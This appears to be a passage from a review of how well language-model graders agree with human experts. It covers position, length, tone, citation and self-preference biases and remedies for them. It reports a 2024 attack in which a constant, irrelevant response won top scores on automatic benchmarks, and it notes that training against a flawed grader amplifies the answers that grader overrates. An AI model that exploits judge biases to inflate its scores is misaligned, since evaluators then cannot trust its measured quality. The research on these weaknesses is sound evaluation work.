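*Rank correlation* depends only on the order of the scores. If an expert gives three essays 4, 6 and 7 points and a judge gives them 7, 8 and 9, Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is 1, the maximum, even though the judge scores every essay too high. Pearson's correlation, r, measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, so it also doesn't change if a judge adds the same number of points to every score. Both measures are more useful for checking how a judge ranks essays than for checking whether its scores are at the right level.

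High agreement on individual answers doesn't guarantee a correct ranking of systems either. Suppose an expert and a grader each mark 100 answers from each of two systems:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the expert passes | 80 | 74 |
| Of these, answers the grader fails | 6 | 1 |
| Other answers the grader passes | 1 | 7 |
| Answers the grader passes in total | 75 | 80 |

The expert and the grader agree on 185 of the 200 answers, or 92.5 percent, with a kappa of 0.79. But the expert puts system A ahead by six points, while the grader puts system B ahead by five, because the grader's few errors count against A and in favour of B. An evaluator comparing systems should therefore check the grader's errors on each system separately.

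In Raina and colleagues' study, the automated judges' ratings of individual answers correlated only weakly with the students' ratings, but the students and the judges all ranked the three prompting methods in the same order.

### What human agreement is a fair comparison

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared automated judges with people on several datasets. On PandaLM, a set of pairwise comparisons, the best judge had a kappa of 0.75, well below the 0.92 that people reached. On graded technical answers, the best judge had a lower kappa, 0.62, but this was slightly above the 0.56 that people reached.

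A grader's agreement with the majority of human annotators is not directly comparable to the agreement between two annotators, because a majority vote is usually more accurate than one person. In *SciIntBench* (2026), three annotators labelled 1,000 model responses to requests that tested norms of research integrity. Pairs of annotators agreed on 90.5 to 93.2 percent of responses, and two language model judges matched the annotators' majority on 90.8 and 91.5 percent. If the labels are two-way decisions and annotators err independently, pairwise agreement of 92 percent means that each annotator is right about 96 percent of the time. Under those assumptions, a fourth annotator of the same quality would match the majority about 95 percent of the time, so both judges did somewhat worse than another annotator would have.

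The agreement rate can depend even more on which expert judgment the grader is compared with. In one study covered by the healthcare review, an automated grader agreed with at least one expert in 83 percent of cases, but with the majority of experts in only 51 percent.

Developers can inflate a grader's agreement with human experts by tuning it on the data they use to test it. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that investigate security incidents, human analysts agreed with one another on 94.2 percent of findings. The automated scoring agreed with them on 91.3 percent, but its developers had adjusted it to maximise agreement with those same annotations. Agreement on new reports would probably be lower.

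### Recent results, from security reports to proofs

In recent studies, agreement ranges from near-perfect to very weak. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested automated graders on AI agents' reports of their investigations into hacked servers. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) used an automated grader to mark answers to German law exams. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study of professional work, had an automated grader choose between documents such as spreadsheets and slide decks. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) had seven automated graders mark university-level proofs.

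| Study | What people graded | Grader and people | People and one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 60 checkpoints in 10 agent runs each | Weighted kappa 0.94 | One expert, so no comparison |
| *SciIntBench* | 1,000 responses | Kappa 0.86 and 0.87 | Kappa 0.85 to 0.89 |
| Nagl and colleagues | 45 exam answers | r = 0.76; kappa 0.60 on pass or fail | Highest and lowest scores 24 points apart on average, out of 100 |
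| Patwardhan and colleagues | Work on 208 tasks | 65.7% | 70.8% |
| Gonzalez and colleagues | More than 1,300 proofs | Closest judge passed 72%, Llama 4 Maverick 90%, experts 68% | Usually two experts, with a third settling disagreements |
| Raina and colleagues | 60 analyses of 22 court cases | ρ = 0.16 to 0.33 | Alpha 0.09 |

#### Security reports and simple rubrics

In SecRespond, the agreement was close even though the agents' reports were open-ended. Security experts had divided each incident into checkpoints, such as finding a particular malicious file, and automated judges scored how well the agent detected and planned to fix each one. The mean of three judges' scores differed from the expert's score by 0.15 points on average, and the judges were slightly stricter. The study also found that 98 percent of the scores were within one point of the expert's, but this is less informative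 because one point is half of the planning scale, which runs from 0 to 2. Only one expert scored the reports, so the study cannot show whether a second expert would have agreed with the first.

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND study (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), compared five ways of using a language model as a grader on four benchmarks that experts had graded. Giving the model a single rubric worked best, reducing its normalised average error by 9 to 25 percentage points. In several cases this method was at least as accurate as nonexpert human graders, at less than a thousandth of the cost. This is a good reason to use the model instead of nonexperts, but it doesn't show that the model can replace experts.

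#### Law exams and professional work

On the German law exams, the judge's average score was almost identical to the reviewers' average. On individual answers, its score differed from the average of three blind reviewers by about 11 points out of 100, well within the reviewers' own disagreements. The three reviewers' grades in BenGER were 5.2 points apart on a scale from 0 to 18. Nagl and colleagues compare this with an earlier experiment by Hufeld, in which 23 graders marked 15 German law exams and the highest and lowest grades for an exam were 6.5 points apart on average.

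A range tends to grow with the number of graders, so the two similar figures don't imply similar levels of disagreement. If grades are roughly normally distributed, the ranges imply a standard deviation of about 1.7 points for Hufeld's graders and 3.1 for BenGER's reviewers. The judge was therefore compared with reviewers who disagreed unusually often.

The GDPval figures need a different kind of care. A preference for the model's work counts as 1, a preference for the human professional's work as 0, and a tie as 0.5. Agreement is the average of

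$$1 - |H - A|$$

where H is the human's score and A the grader's. If one calls a tie and the other picks a winner, they still get half credit, so 65.7 percent isn't the rate of identical verdicts. Two graders who picked winners at random, without ties, would score 50 percent. Above that level, experts gain 20.8 points and the automated grader 15.7, or about three quarters as much. The five-point gap is therefore more serious than it first appears. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend expert grading and call their grader experimental, although experts need over an hour for each comparison.

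#### University proofs

Gonzalez and colleagues recruited 48 experts, who spent more than 1,000 hours grading proofs that five language models had written for 272 problems. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9 out of 1, meaning that it was complete apart from minor gaps in presentation. The overall pass rates make some judges look nearly as strict as the experts, but the errors on flawed and sound proofs tell a different story. Several figures below follow from the published pass and error rates:

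| Judge | Flawed proofs passed | Sound proofs failed | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 38% | 9% | 82% | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40% | 12% | 79% | 0.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% | 2% | 74% | 0.28 |

DeepSeek-V3 came closest to the experts' pass rate partly because it made more errors, and the flawed proofs it passed offset the correct ones it failed. GPT-5.2 Pro agreed with the experts more often, about as often as GPT-4 had agreed with people on chatbot answers in 2023. But it passed more than a third of the flawed proofs, so developers who use it to certify proofs would accept many incorrect ones.

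The errors also depended on the subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick gave scores that were on average 0.36 too high, on a scale from 0 to 1. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3's scores were on average 0.14 too low, perhaps because it deducted points for leaving out standard steps that experts accept without seeing them written out. A leaderboard for all of mathematics would mix these errors. All seven judges were models from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

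#### Essays and human rights cases

In *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) tested six GPT and Llama models, without training them for the task, on more than 5,000 student essays. They describe the agreement with human graders as relatively weak. The models tended to score short or underdeveloped essays higher than people did, and longer essays with minor language errors lower. Their scores were consistent with their own written feedback, which praised higher-scoring essays more, so a teacher who read the feedback might find a score convincing even when other teachers would have given a different one.

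In Raina and colleagues' study, a language model analysed cases from the European Court of Human Rights, and three automated graders and three law students rated how complete its reasoning was. The automated graders agreed with one another much more than the students did (an alpha of 0.41 against 0.09), but their ratings correlated only weakly with the students' average. Raina and colleagues conclude that the automated graders are reliable but not valid, because they share a pattern that differs from human judgment.

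The students' disagreement makes it hard to tell how accurate the judges are. If 0.09 is the reliability of one student's rating, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.23, and even a flawless judge would correlate with that average at only about 0.48. The best judge reached 0.33. Nearly all the ratings were also near the top of the scale, so there was little variation for any two raters to agree on. The study can't justify using the judges in place of people, but it is weaker evidence that the judges are wrong.

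### Why some graders do better than others

One likely reason is that some graders have a reference answer and can check whether an answer matches it, which is easier than working out whether the answer is right. A small mathematics test by Zheng and colleagues supports this explanation, since giving GPT-4 a reference sharply reduced the number of wrong answers it accepted.

*LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) used an automated judge to decide whether a reported security flaw matched the known evidence of a vulnerability. The judge agreed with two doctoral students on 48 of 50 findings, and the students agreed with each other on all 50. Both of the judge's errors were wrongful rejections. The researchers then checked every match the judge had accepted in the full evaluation and found one mistake. This second check is especially useful because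 it tests directly for false passes.

A reference can also mislead a grader that applies it too literally. *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026) covers questions about long conversation histories. Read literally, the benchmark's rubric credits any response that contains the reference answer, even if there is little sign that the model worked it out. Raina and colleagues' raters had the Court's assessment as a reference, but still agreed poorly. It is easy to match a response to a file name or a date, but much harder to match it to several pages of legal argument that a good answer could make in another way.

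Structured criteria improve agreement when they give the grader something specific to look for. On the law exams, agreement was highest for the parts of the mark with structured criteria and lowest for presentation and form. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) examined replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Kappa ranged from 0.97 for whether the reply failed to refer the user to help to 0.34 for whether it embellished what the user had said.

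However, a more structured or stricter rubric does not always improve automated grading. Dev and colleagues found that grading each criterion in a rubric separately consistently did worse than using the whole rubric. Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter rubric that penalised the use of advanced theorems without derivation. The correlation between its scores and the experts' scores barely changed, from 0.69 to 0.67, and its average scores fell only slightly.

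This suggests that agreement depends on how difficult the task is relative to the grader's ability. To grade a proof, a judge has to notice a missing case or a false step, which may require almost as much skill as writing the proof. Gonzalez and colleagues cite earlier evidence that judges fail on problems they cannot solve themselves. Their own results fit this explanation, since some judges inflated scores most in combinatorics, one of the hardest subjects for the models writing proofs. But the judges and the proof writers were mostly different models, so the comparison is indirect.

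The *expertise of the human raters* also affects measured agreement. An automated grader that agrees with nonexperts may share their mistakes, such as accepting a confident argument with a gap in it, while one that disagrees may detect problems they miss. The human graders for GDPval worked in the relevant occupations, and those who graded proofs worked within their own research areas, so disagreement with them is stronger evidence against an automated grader than disagreement with the law students.

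Most of these comparisons are between studies that differ in several ways. The SecRespond judges had specific checkpoints, an easier matching task and a single expert to agree with, so that study alone can't show which of these mattered most.

### Panels of judges

Developers often combine several judges, hoping that their errors will cancel out. If three judges are each right 80 percent of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right 89.6 percent of the time, but if they always make the same errors, the vote is no more accurate than a single judge.

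Yang and colleagues measured where real panels fall between these extremes. They sampled the same judge several times on each question and estimated the correlation between its errors. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately difficult comparisons, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. In their statistical model, an error correlation of 0.7 reduces the accuracy of the three-judge panel above from 89.6 to about 80.5 percent, and a correlation of 0.3 reduces it to about 84 percent.

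In one example, panels of one, three and five samples from the smallest Qwen3 model were right 46.3, 47.5 and 48.2 percent of the time. This is a poor test of panels, because when a judge is right less than half the time, adding independent votes would lower its accuracy. The results from all the repeated-sample panels together are more convincing. Predictions that assumed independent errors were typically off by 8 percentage points on LLMBar and 9 on PandaLM, compared with less than one for predictions that allowed for correlation.

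Yang and colleagues found that panels of different models also did worse than they would if the models' errors were independent. In the psychosis study, the majority vote of three judges from different developers had a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, while the best single judge had a kappa of 0.75.

In *SciIntBench*, the two automated judges came from different companies, and each disagreed with the human majority on about 9 percent of responses. If those disagreements had been independent, the judges would have agreed with each other about 84 percent of the time, but they agreed on 96.3 percent of a larger set of responses. The judges apparently shared most of their disagreements with people, so a vote between them would not have removed many. Some of the shared disagreements could be human mistakes, but the judges' agreement is not enough to identify which ones.

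Averaging the judges' scores reduces biases particular to one judge more than errors they all share. In SecRespond, the GPT judge was stricter than the Claude and Gemini judges, and averaging reduces the effect of that strictness. But if all three accept the same plausible but useless repair, averaging won't correct the error.

### Which answers an agreement figure covers

An agreement figure applies only to outputs like those in the sample. In the LongMemEval study, the automated grader agreed with the settled human grades on 92 of 99 randomly sampled answers, with a kappa of 0.81. It agreed on only 14 of the 21 other answers reviewed, which lowered the kappa for all 120 to 0.71.

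Small samples also leave a lot of uncertainty. The code-auditing judge's 48 out of 50 is 96 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval is about 87 to 99 percent.

Agreement can also be lower on machine-written text, which is usually what evaluators want to grade. On the German law exams, the judge's correlation with the reviewers was 0.76 for human-written answers and 0.64 for model-written ones. Nagl and colleagues also tested whether the judge could replace a reviewer. With a small allowance in its favour, it did at least as well as three of the five reviewers on human-written answers, but none of the five on model-written ones. All six judges they tried did worse on this test when the answers were model-written. There were only 15 such answers, and even the result for human-written answers was very uncertain, with an interval of 15 to 95 percent for the share of reviewers the judge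 matched or beat.

In *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026), which examined reports on humanitarian emergencies, one automated judge's kappa with human labels fell from 0.76 on professional reports to 0.47 on machine-written ones, and another's fell from 0.86 to 0.73. In GDPval, the GPT-5-based grader agreed less with experts on the work of capable OpenAI models, possibly because it favoured output like its own. Experts also agreed less with each other on stronger models' work, which is harder to tell apart from a professional's. A developer who validates a grader on today's model may therefore overestimate how well it will grade the next model's work.

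Changing the judge also requires a new study. Yang and colleagues found that no judge was best on all four of their datasets, and that moving from one MiniMax release to the next brought no reliable improvement. Later work on biases and on correcting scores with human labels addresses some of these problems but still depends on suitable human judgments.

Experts sometimes disagree so much that the right answer is in doubt. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared pairs of AI-generated research reports. Two experts agreed only 58 percent of the time, while a language model judge agreed with an individual expert 68 percent of the time. If one report in each pair was better, and the experts and the judge erred independently, each expert would be right about 70 percent of the time and the judge about 95 percent. But the study used only ten pairs, and the confidence interval for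 the judge's agreement ran from 54 to 80 percent. With the experts' accuracy held at 70 percent, the judge could be right anywhere from 60 to 100 percent of the time.

The experts may also have disagreed because they valued different things, and neither report was better. The judge would then have a consistent preference that happened to be more common among these experts, and "right 95 percent of the time" would be meaningless. Asking each expert to explain their choice, or to judge the same pair again after a delay, would help distinguish careless errors from differences in values.

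## What biases controlled tests find in language model graders

An agreement study shows how often a grader disagrees with experts, but not why. To look for causes, researchers run *perturbation tests*. They change one irrelevant feature of an answer or prompt, keep everything else the same, and check whether the grader's verdict changes.

A *bias* is an error that systematically follows some feature of the comparison, such as the order or length of the answers. A judge that tends to choose whichever answer comes first has a position bias. *Random error* follows no such feature, as when a judge gives different verdicts on identical prompts. Random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but biases do not. If a judge gives extra credit for length, the system with longer answers keeps its advantage however many questions the evaluator adds.

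### Separating bias from random error

A language model judge sometimes gives a different verdict when it sees the same prompt again, so not every change after a prompt is altered is caused by the alteration. To account for this, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, sent the judge each original prompt twice and each altered prompt once. They measured the *excess*, which is the share of verdicts that change after the alteration minus the share that change on plain repetition. Claude Haiku 5.5 changed about 15% of its verdicts when they swapped the order of two answers and about 9% when they repeated the prompt unchanged, so the excess was 6 percentage points.

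The excess can understate a bias, because a random change sometimes undoes the effect of the perturbation. Suppose a judge changes 10 of 100 verdicts by chance and a perturbation changes 20. If the two are independent, chance reverses 2 of those 20 and changes 8 of the other 80. The researcher sees 26 changes, subtracts the 10 expected by chance, and reports 16 instead of 20.

Lukassen and colleagues took their tests from CALM, an earlier benchmark of judge biases. Each item has a question, a better answer and a worse one. They compared two older judges with five from 2026: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. The figures are changed verdicts per 100 beyond chance, except in the last row. There the verdict should change, so the figure counts verdicts that wrongly stayed the same.

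| Change | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five 2026 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the answers swapped | 37 | 21 | 1 to 6 |
| Worse answer padded | 16 | 2 | 0 to 3 |
| Better answer padded | 7 | 4 | 10 to 19 |
| Invented citation added to the worse answer | 13 | 12 | 9 to 32 |
| Invented citation added to the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26 to 35 |
| Either answer rewritten in an emotional tone | 17 | 30 | 29 to 38 |
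| Better answer's reasoning made absurd | 35 | 1 | 2 to 10 |

### Position

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had language models compare pairs of similar answers that GPT-3.5 had written to the same question, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65 percent of the time. Claude-v1 did so only 24 percent of the time, and in 75 percent of cases it chose whichever answer came first. The test was hard, because even people could not always tell the answers apart.

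Lukassen and colleagues found almost no position bias in the 2026 judges they tested. Every prompt included an instruction to ignore the order of the answers, which may have helped, although GPT-3.5 Turbo received the same instruction and still changed 37 verdicts when that order changed.

Some recent judges still have position bias. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, showed 21 judges each pair of answers in both orders and measured how far the win rate of the answer shown first was from 50 percent. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. They switched off the reasoning that some of these models normally do before answering, so the results may differ in ordinary use.

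Qwen 3 8B, the most biased judge in the study, was also the most repeatable, with a reliability of 0.992 when given the same items again. An evaluator who checked only repeatability would have rated it the most dependable.

A judge can also be nearly neutral on one dataset and badly biased on another. Norman and colleagues found a distance of only 4.1 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 on chatbot answers. But in *BayesJudge* (2026), the same model chose the same position in both orders for 795 pairs from SummEval, a collection of news summaries, and in 794 of them it chose the second position. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no position bias on the same data.

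Position bias also appears in *typed decision models*, a new and cheaper kind of judge that outputs a probability for each allowed verdict instead of writing text. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight of them and found that swapping the order of the answers changed 8 to 24 more verdicts per 100 than expected by chance. Two of the eight were built from Qwen3.8-27B. They exceeded chance by 8 and 14 verdicts per 100, compared with 6 for Qwen3.8-27B itself.

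### Length

Zheng and colleagues tested whether graders prefer padded answers. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and put the rephrased list in front of the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 preferred it in 2.

Recent judges tend to penalise padding rather than reward it. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the worse answer, the 2026 judges' verdicts hardly changed. When they padded the better one, 10 to 19 of 100 verdicts changed, nearly always against the padded answer. A test that pads only the worse answer would miss this bias, because a judge that penalises padding would look accurate.

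It is debatable whether this penalty is an error. The judges were told to ignore length, but the padding was deliberately redundant, and many readers would consider redundancy a fault. No human raters checked whether the padded answers were still the better ones.

Norman and colleagues instead correlated the difference in length between two answers with the judge's verdict, and found a correlation below 0.011 for all 21 judges. This is weaker evidence than a padding test, because longer answers also differ in content, and a preference for detail could offset a penalty for repetition. They also used only one prompt, and they warn against concluding that length no longer matters. Still, both studies suggest that the strong preference for longer answers found in 2023 has faded in recent judges.

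### Style, tone and citations

The largest effects in the table come from emotional tone. GPT-4-Turbo rewrote answers to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful without changing their conclusions. The pooled figure of 29 to 38 combines two very different results. Rewriting the worse answer made little difference, since the judges already rejected it, but rewriting the better answer lowered its share of wins by 55 to 77 percentage points.

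Some of these changed verdicts may have been sound. Both answers in each pair were correct, and the better one was better only because it was clearer and more coherent. An angry rewrite can make an answer less clear. Whether a verdict changed also depended mostly on the particular rewrite, not on the judge, so some rewrites may have made the answer itself worse. Measuring the effect of tone alone would require rewrites shown to preserve clarity.

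Two studies seem to contradict each other on whether judges favor answers with citations. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, compared plain answers with the same content with source titles, citation markers or blocks of evidence added. A judge should call these pairs a tie. On general-knowledge questions, GPT-5.5 chose the version with citations 85.8 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9 percent and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2 percent. Source labels alone had a strong effect and extra text without them did not, so added length did not explain the preference. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, an added citation made the 2026 judges less likely to choose an answer.

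The studies differed in both their models and their citations. Zhao and colleagues presented evidence that belonged to the question. Lukassen and colleagues added invented books, web addresses and quotations, some of them implausible, and a judge may be right to penalize answers that include these. A test with real citations could settle whether the penalty is a bias.

### Fluent but wrong answers

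To test a grader for leniency, researchers change something that should affect its verdict and check whether the verdict changes. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 could misgrade answers even to an elementary mathematics problem that it solved correctly when asked separately, because the answers in the prompt misled it. When they asked it to reason step by step before judging, it accepted fewer than half as many wrong answers in their mathematics test.

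The 2026 judges did well on the leniency test in the table, which corrupted the better answer's reasoning but kept its correct conclusion. They overlooked the damage in only 2 to 10 of 100 cases. But some of the damage was obvious. In one example, the price of a pen depended on unicorn horns and the square root of a dragon's scale. Expert graders of university proofs have found that capable judges pass many proofs with plausible errors, so this test is weak evidence that judges catch subtle mistakes.

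To test whether a convincing presentation could make up for a wrong conclusion, Zhao and colleagues added citations to the wrong answer and left the correct one plain. The three commercial judges still chose the correct answer at least 93 percent of the time. Presentation therefore seems to matter most when answers are close in quality, at least if the error is in the final answer.

The most extreme failure came from a deliberate attack in 2024, in which Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues reached top scores on three automatic benchmarks with a constant response unrelated to any question. A high score on such a benchmark alone therefore does not prove that a model answers questions well, particularly if the model's developer had a reason to manipulate the score. The attack does not show that ordinary submissions have inflated scores, because they contain real attempts at an answer and were not designed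 to deceive the judge.

### Self-preference

Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4, as a judge, gave its own answers a win rate about 10 percent higher than people did. Claude-v1 gave its own answers a win rate about 25 percent higher, while GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The researchers could not tell whether this was bias, because the samples were small and it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without also changing its quality.

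Self-preference is hard to measure mainly because a judge's own answers may be better than the alternatives. If a judge prefers its own answers 70 percent of the time, and they are better 70 percent of the time, it has made no systematic error. A study of self-preference therefore needs some way to establish how often the judge should have preferred its own answers.

#### Outside judges as the standard

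One solution is to use other models' verdicts as the standard, as *Beyond the Surface* (2025) did with GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared the rank each judge gave its own medical answer with the ranks outside judges gave that answer. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did. The judges also favoured answers from other models in their own family by about the same amount.

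Hiding the models' names does not help much to reduce self-preference. The judges favoured their own answers even when they could not see the names, and revealing the names made this preference about 8 percent smaller.

One possible explanation is that a model makes the same errors when grading as when answering. If a model has learned the wrong dose for a drug, it will recommend that dose and then mark the recommendation as correct, whoever wrote it. Other judges without this error will rank the answer lower. The shared error distorts the score just as a preference for the model's own writing would, but hiding who wrote the answer won't correct it.

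#### Equally wrong answers as a control

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) looked at questions the judge had answered wrongly. Voting for its own answer is then always a mistake, but not necessarily a biased one, because a model that cannot answer a question may also be bad at grading it. As a control, they replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They counted as self-preference only the votes the judge gave its own answer beyond those it gave the replacement.

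For MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, the results for four of the eleven judges were:

| Judge | Average probability of voting for its own wrong answer | Extra probability compared with other models' wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.5% | 0.3 points |
| Gemma 2 27B | 43.2% | 0.9 points |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.4% | 23.3 points |

All four judges seem to favour their own outputs until the control is applied, which almost eliminates the effect for two of them but leaves it large for the other two. Across 37,448 evaluation pairs from reproductions of earlier studies, only 10.4 percent of the measured self-preference exceeded the control.

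That average doesn't describe a typical judge, because it combines judges that favoured their own wrong answers more than the control with others that favoured them less. GPT-4, for instance, was about 18 percentage points less likely to choose its own inferior news summaries than other models' inferior summaries. The effect tended to be larger in larger models, and most of the models date from 2024 or earlier. The control also matches answers only by outcome, so the matched wrong answers may differ in how persuasive they are. Roytburg and colleagues got similar but less precise estimates when they used only controls with the same wrong answer as the judge's.

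#### The same answers under different judges

A third method compares how several judges treat the same model's answers. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open-weight model families compare answers from models in those same families. No judge graded its own answers, so the study tested whether judges favor other models in their family.

The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers a score of 62.0 percent, counting an unresolved comparison as half a win, and gave the other families 46.0 percent on average. This 16-point gap overstates the judge's bias, because comparing one judge's scores across families mostly measured which family wrote better answers. The other judges also rated Qwen highly, at 54.4 percent, so the Qwen judge's same-family advantage was 7.6 points. The Yi judge gave Yi 49.7 percent and the rest 50.1, but its same-family advantage was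 also 7.6 points, since the other judges gave Yi only 42.1 percent.

After this correction, all four families favoured their own, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. Adding human preferences to the statistical model barely changed the estimate. The human raters agreed only moderately with one another, so small differences in quality could still account for part of this preference.

Part of the advantage may come from familiarity. The judges gave the tokens of same-family answers about twice the probability, on average, of tokens in other answers. Controlling for this difference reduced the family effect by 61 percent. A judge may therefore give higher scores to text that has a low loss under its own predictions, although this analysis cannot establish the cause.

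In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten judges initially seemed to favour their own selections, but after correction no score showed a significant preference. Kimi K2.6 had the largest apparent preference, yet nearly all the other judges also rated its selections highly. The overall apparent preference came from such differences in the quality of the selections and from two judges that gave inflated ratings and distinguished poorly between good and bad work.

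The evidence supports an effect that is real but uneven, and usually much smaller than in the raw numbers. The best-controlled estimates come from older models, and the medical results are a reason to keep testing newer ones.

### What the remedies fix, and what they cost

#### Both orders

The simplest remedy for position bias is to run each comparison in both orders. If the judge outputs probabilities, the evaluator can average them across the two orders so that neither answer benefits from its position. For the typed decision models, this doubled the number of judge runs and changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points.

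Zheng and colleagues used a more cautious rule. An answer wins only if the judge prefers it in both orders, and any other result is a tie. This can discard useful information. Suppose a judge gives answer X a 90 percent chance of being better when it comes first and 45 percent when it comes second. The result is a tie because the verdicts conflict, even though the average of 67.5 percent favours X.

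Counting a pair as a tie when the verdict reverses with the order of the answers removes position bias, but it also discards any real preference the judge had. The loss is large when the bias is strong. In Awuni and colleagues' panel, 55.4 percent of verdicts reversed when the order changed, and the rate for the Gemma judge was 78.8 percent. A judge that chose at random would reverse only half of its verdicts, so random error cannot explain rates above 50 percent.

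#### Length-controlled win rates

Yann Dubois and colleagues proposed *length-controlled win rates* in 2024 for AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which a judge compares each model's answers with a baseline model's. They fit a regression to the judge's verdicts. Leaving out a term for the difficulty of each instruction, it has roughly the form

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,d$$

where p is the probability that the model beats the baseline, d is the difference in length, and a is the model's advantage at equal length. The evaluator then sets d to zero and calculates the win rate that the regression predicts.

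Suppose a model wins 60 percent of its comparisons, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.41. If all its answers are longer than the baseline's by the same amount, and the regression attributes 0.50 of the log-odds to length, its log-odds at equal length are 0.41 − 0.50 = −0.09. Controlling for length therefore lowers its win rate from 60 percent to about 48 percent.

The regression cannot separate credit for length itself from credit for something useful in the longer answers, such as a step the shorter ones omit, so it can remove deserved credit. It also uses one coefficient for length, which assumes that length affects all verdicts in a similar way. That assumption fails if a judge rewards relevant detail but penalises padding.

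#### Rubrics and instructions

Telling a judge to ignore a feature doesn't reliably work. Lukassen and colleagues told all their judges to disregard order and length, but the typed decision models still had position biases and the 2026 judges still reacted to padding.

Rubrics have not eliminated self-preference either. In the medical study, removing the ranking rubric did not weaken the bias, and seven of the eight judges still favoured their own answers. The researchers conclude that rubric design is not an effective control. Their test shows that this rubric neither caused the bias nor removed it, but a rubric listing the facts a correct answer must contain might do better.

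A rubric can also introduce position bias, because it lists its score options and criteria in a particular order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) proposes rotating that order so that every score appears equally often in each position, then combining the results.

#### Ties that erase real differences

Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of progressively stricter anti-bias instructions. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.5 chose a slightly more generic answer with citations over a more specific one without them in 50.5 percent of cases. Stricter prompts reduced this to zero.

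A follow-up test used 100 pairs of answers with a clearer difference in quality. In each pair, both answers reached the correct conclusion, but the plain one gave all the supporting evidence and the one with citations left out a necessary step. Two people independently preferred the plain answer in 91 pairs. With the plain prompt, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the plain answer every time. When the instructions put correctness first, Claude chose it 71.5 percent of the time and called the rest ties. With the strictest instructions, which required ties, Claude chose it in 11 percent of cases and GPT-5.5 in 2 percent.

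The last result follows partly from the instructions, so the drop to 71.5 percent is more informative. It also isn't universal, since some equally strict judges kept more of their ability to distinguish the answers. But an evaluator who tested only for bias would have approved the strict prompts, because the judges no longer favoured answers with citations. The judges also still recognised plainly wrong answers, but they lost the ability to tell a well-supported correct answer from a poorly supported one.

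A two-step procedure avoided most of this loss. A first call to the model converted each answer into a record of its conclusion, reasoning and missing support, without the citation formatting. A second call compared the records. With this procedure, the commercial judges chose the better answer in 97 to 100 percent of cases, but it cost more than five times as much as a single judgment. The first step also lists missing support, so it does part of the grading before the comparison.

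### From a bias to a wrong ranking

A perturbation test can show that a judge has a bias, but not how much the bias distorts a particular ranking. The distortion depends on how much more often one system's answers have the feature that triggers the bias. Suppose padding makes an otherwise better answer lose 15 of every 100 verdicts. If two systems pad equally often, their order may not change. If one system pads a fifth of its answers and the other pads none, the bias affects about 3 verdicts in 100, which is enough to reverse a one-point lead but not a ten-point one.

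Biases also matter more for close comparisons. In most of the tests on typed decision models, 30 percent of verdicts changed when the model's initial confidence was below 60 percent, compared with 3 percent when it was above 90 percent. Leading systems often have similar scores, so evaluators rely on close verdicts to rank them. Awuni and colleagues point out that the average family advantage they found, 6.7 points, is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring systems in a top ten from AlpacaEval, where the median gap was 1.09 points. They compared only the sizes and did not rerank the systems.

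Zhao and colleagues came closer to a direct test by ranking four versions of a question-answering system. Versions that displayed citations could rank higher under ordinary judging, and stricter or two-step judging reduced this advantage. But they had designed the versions to differ mainly in presentation, and measuring the distortion in a ranking of real systems still requires human judgments of each system's answers.

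## What happens to quality when a model is trained against a grader

A grader that ranks existing models correctly can still be a bad training signal. When it ranks those models, its mistakes often change each model's score by only a few points, because it misjudges few of their answers. Training a model against the grader makes the answers it overrates more common.

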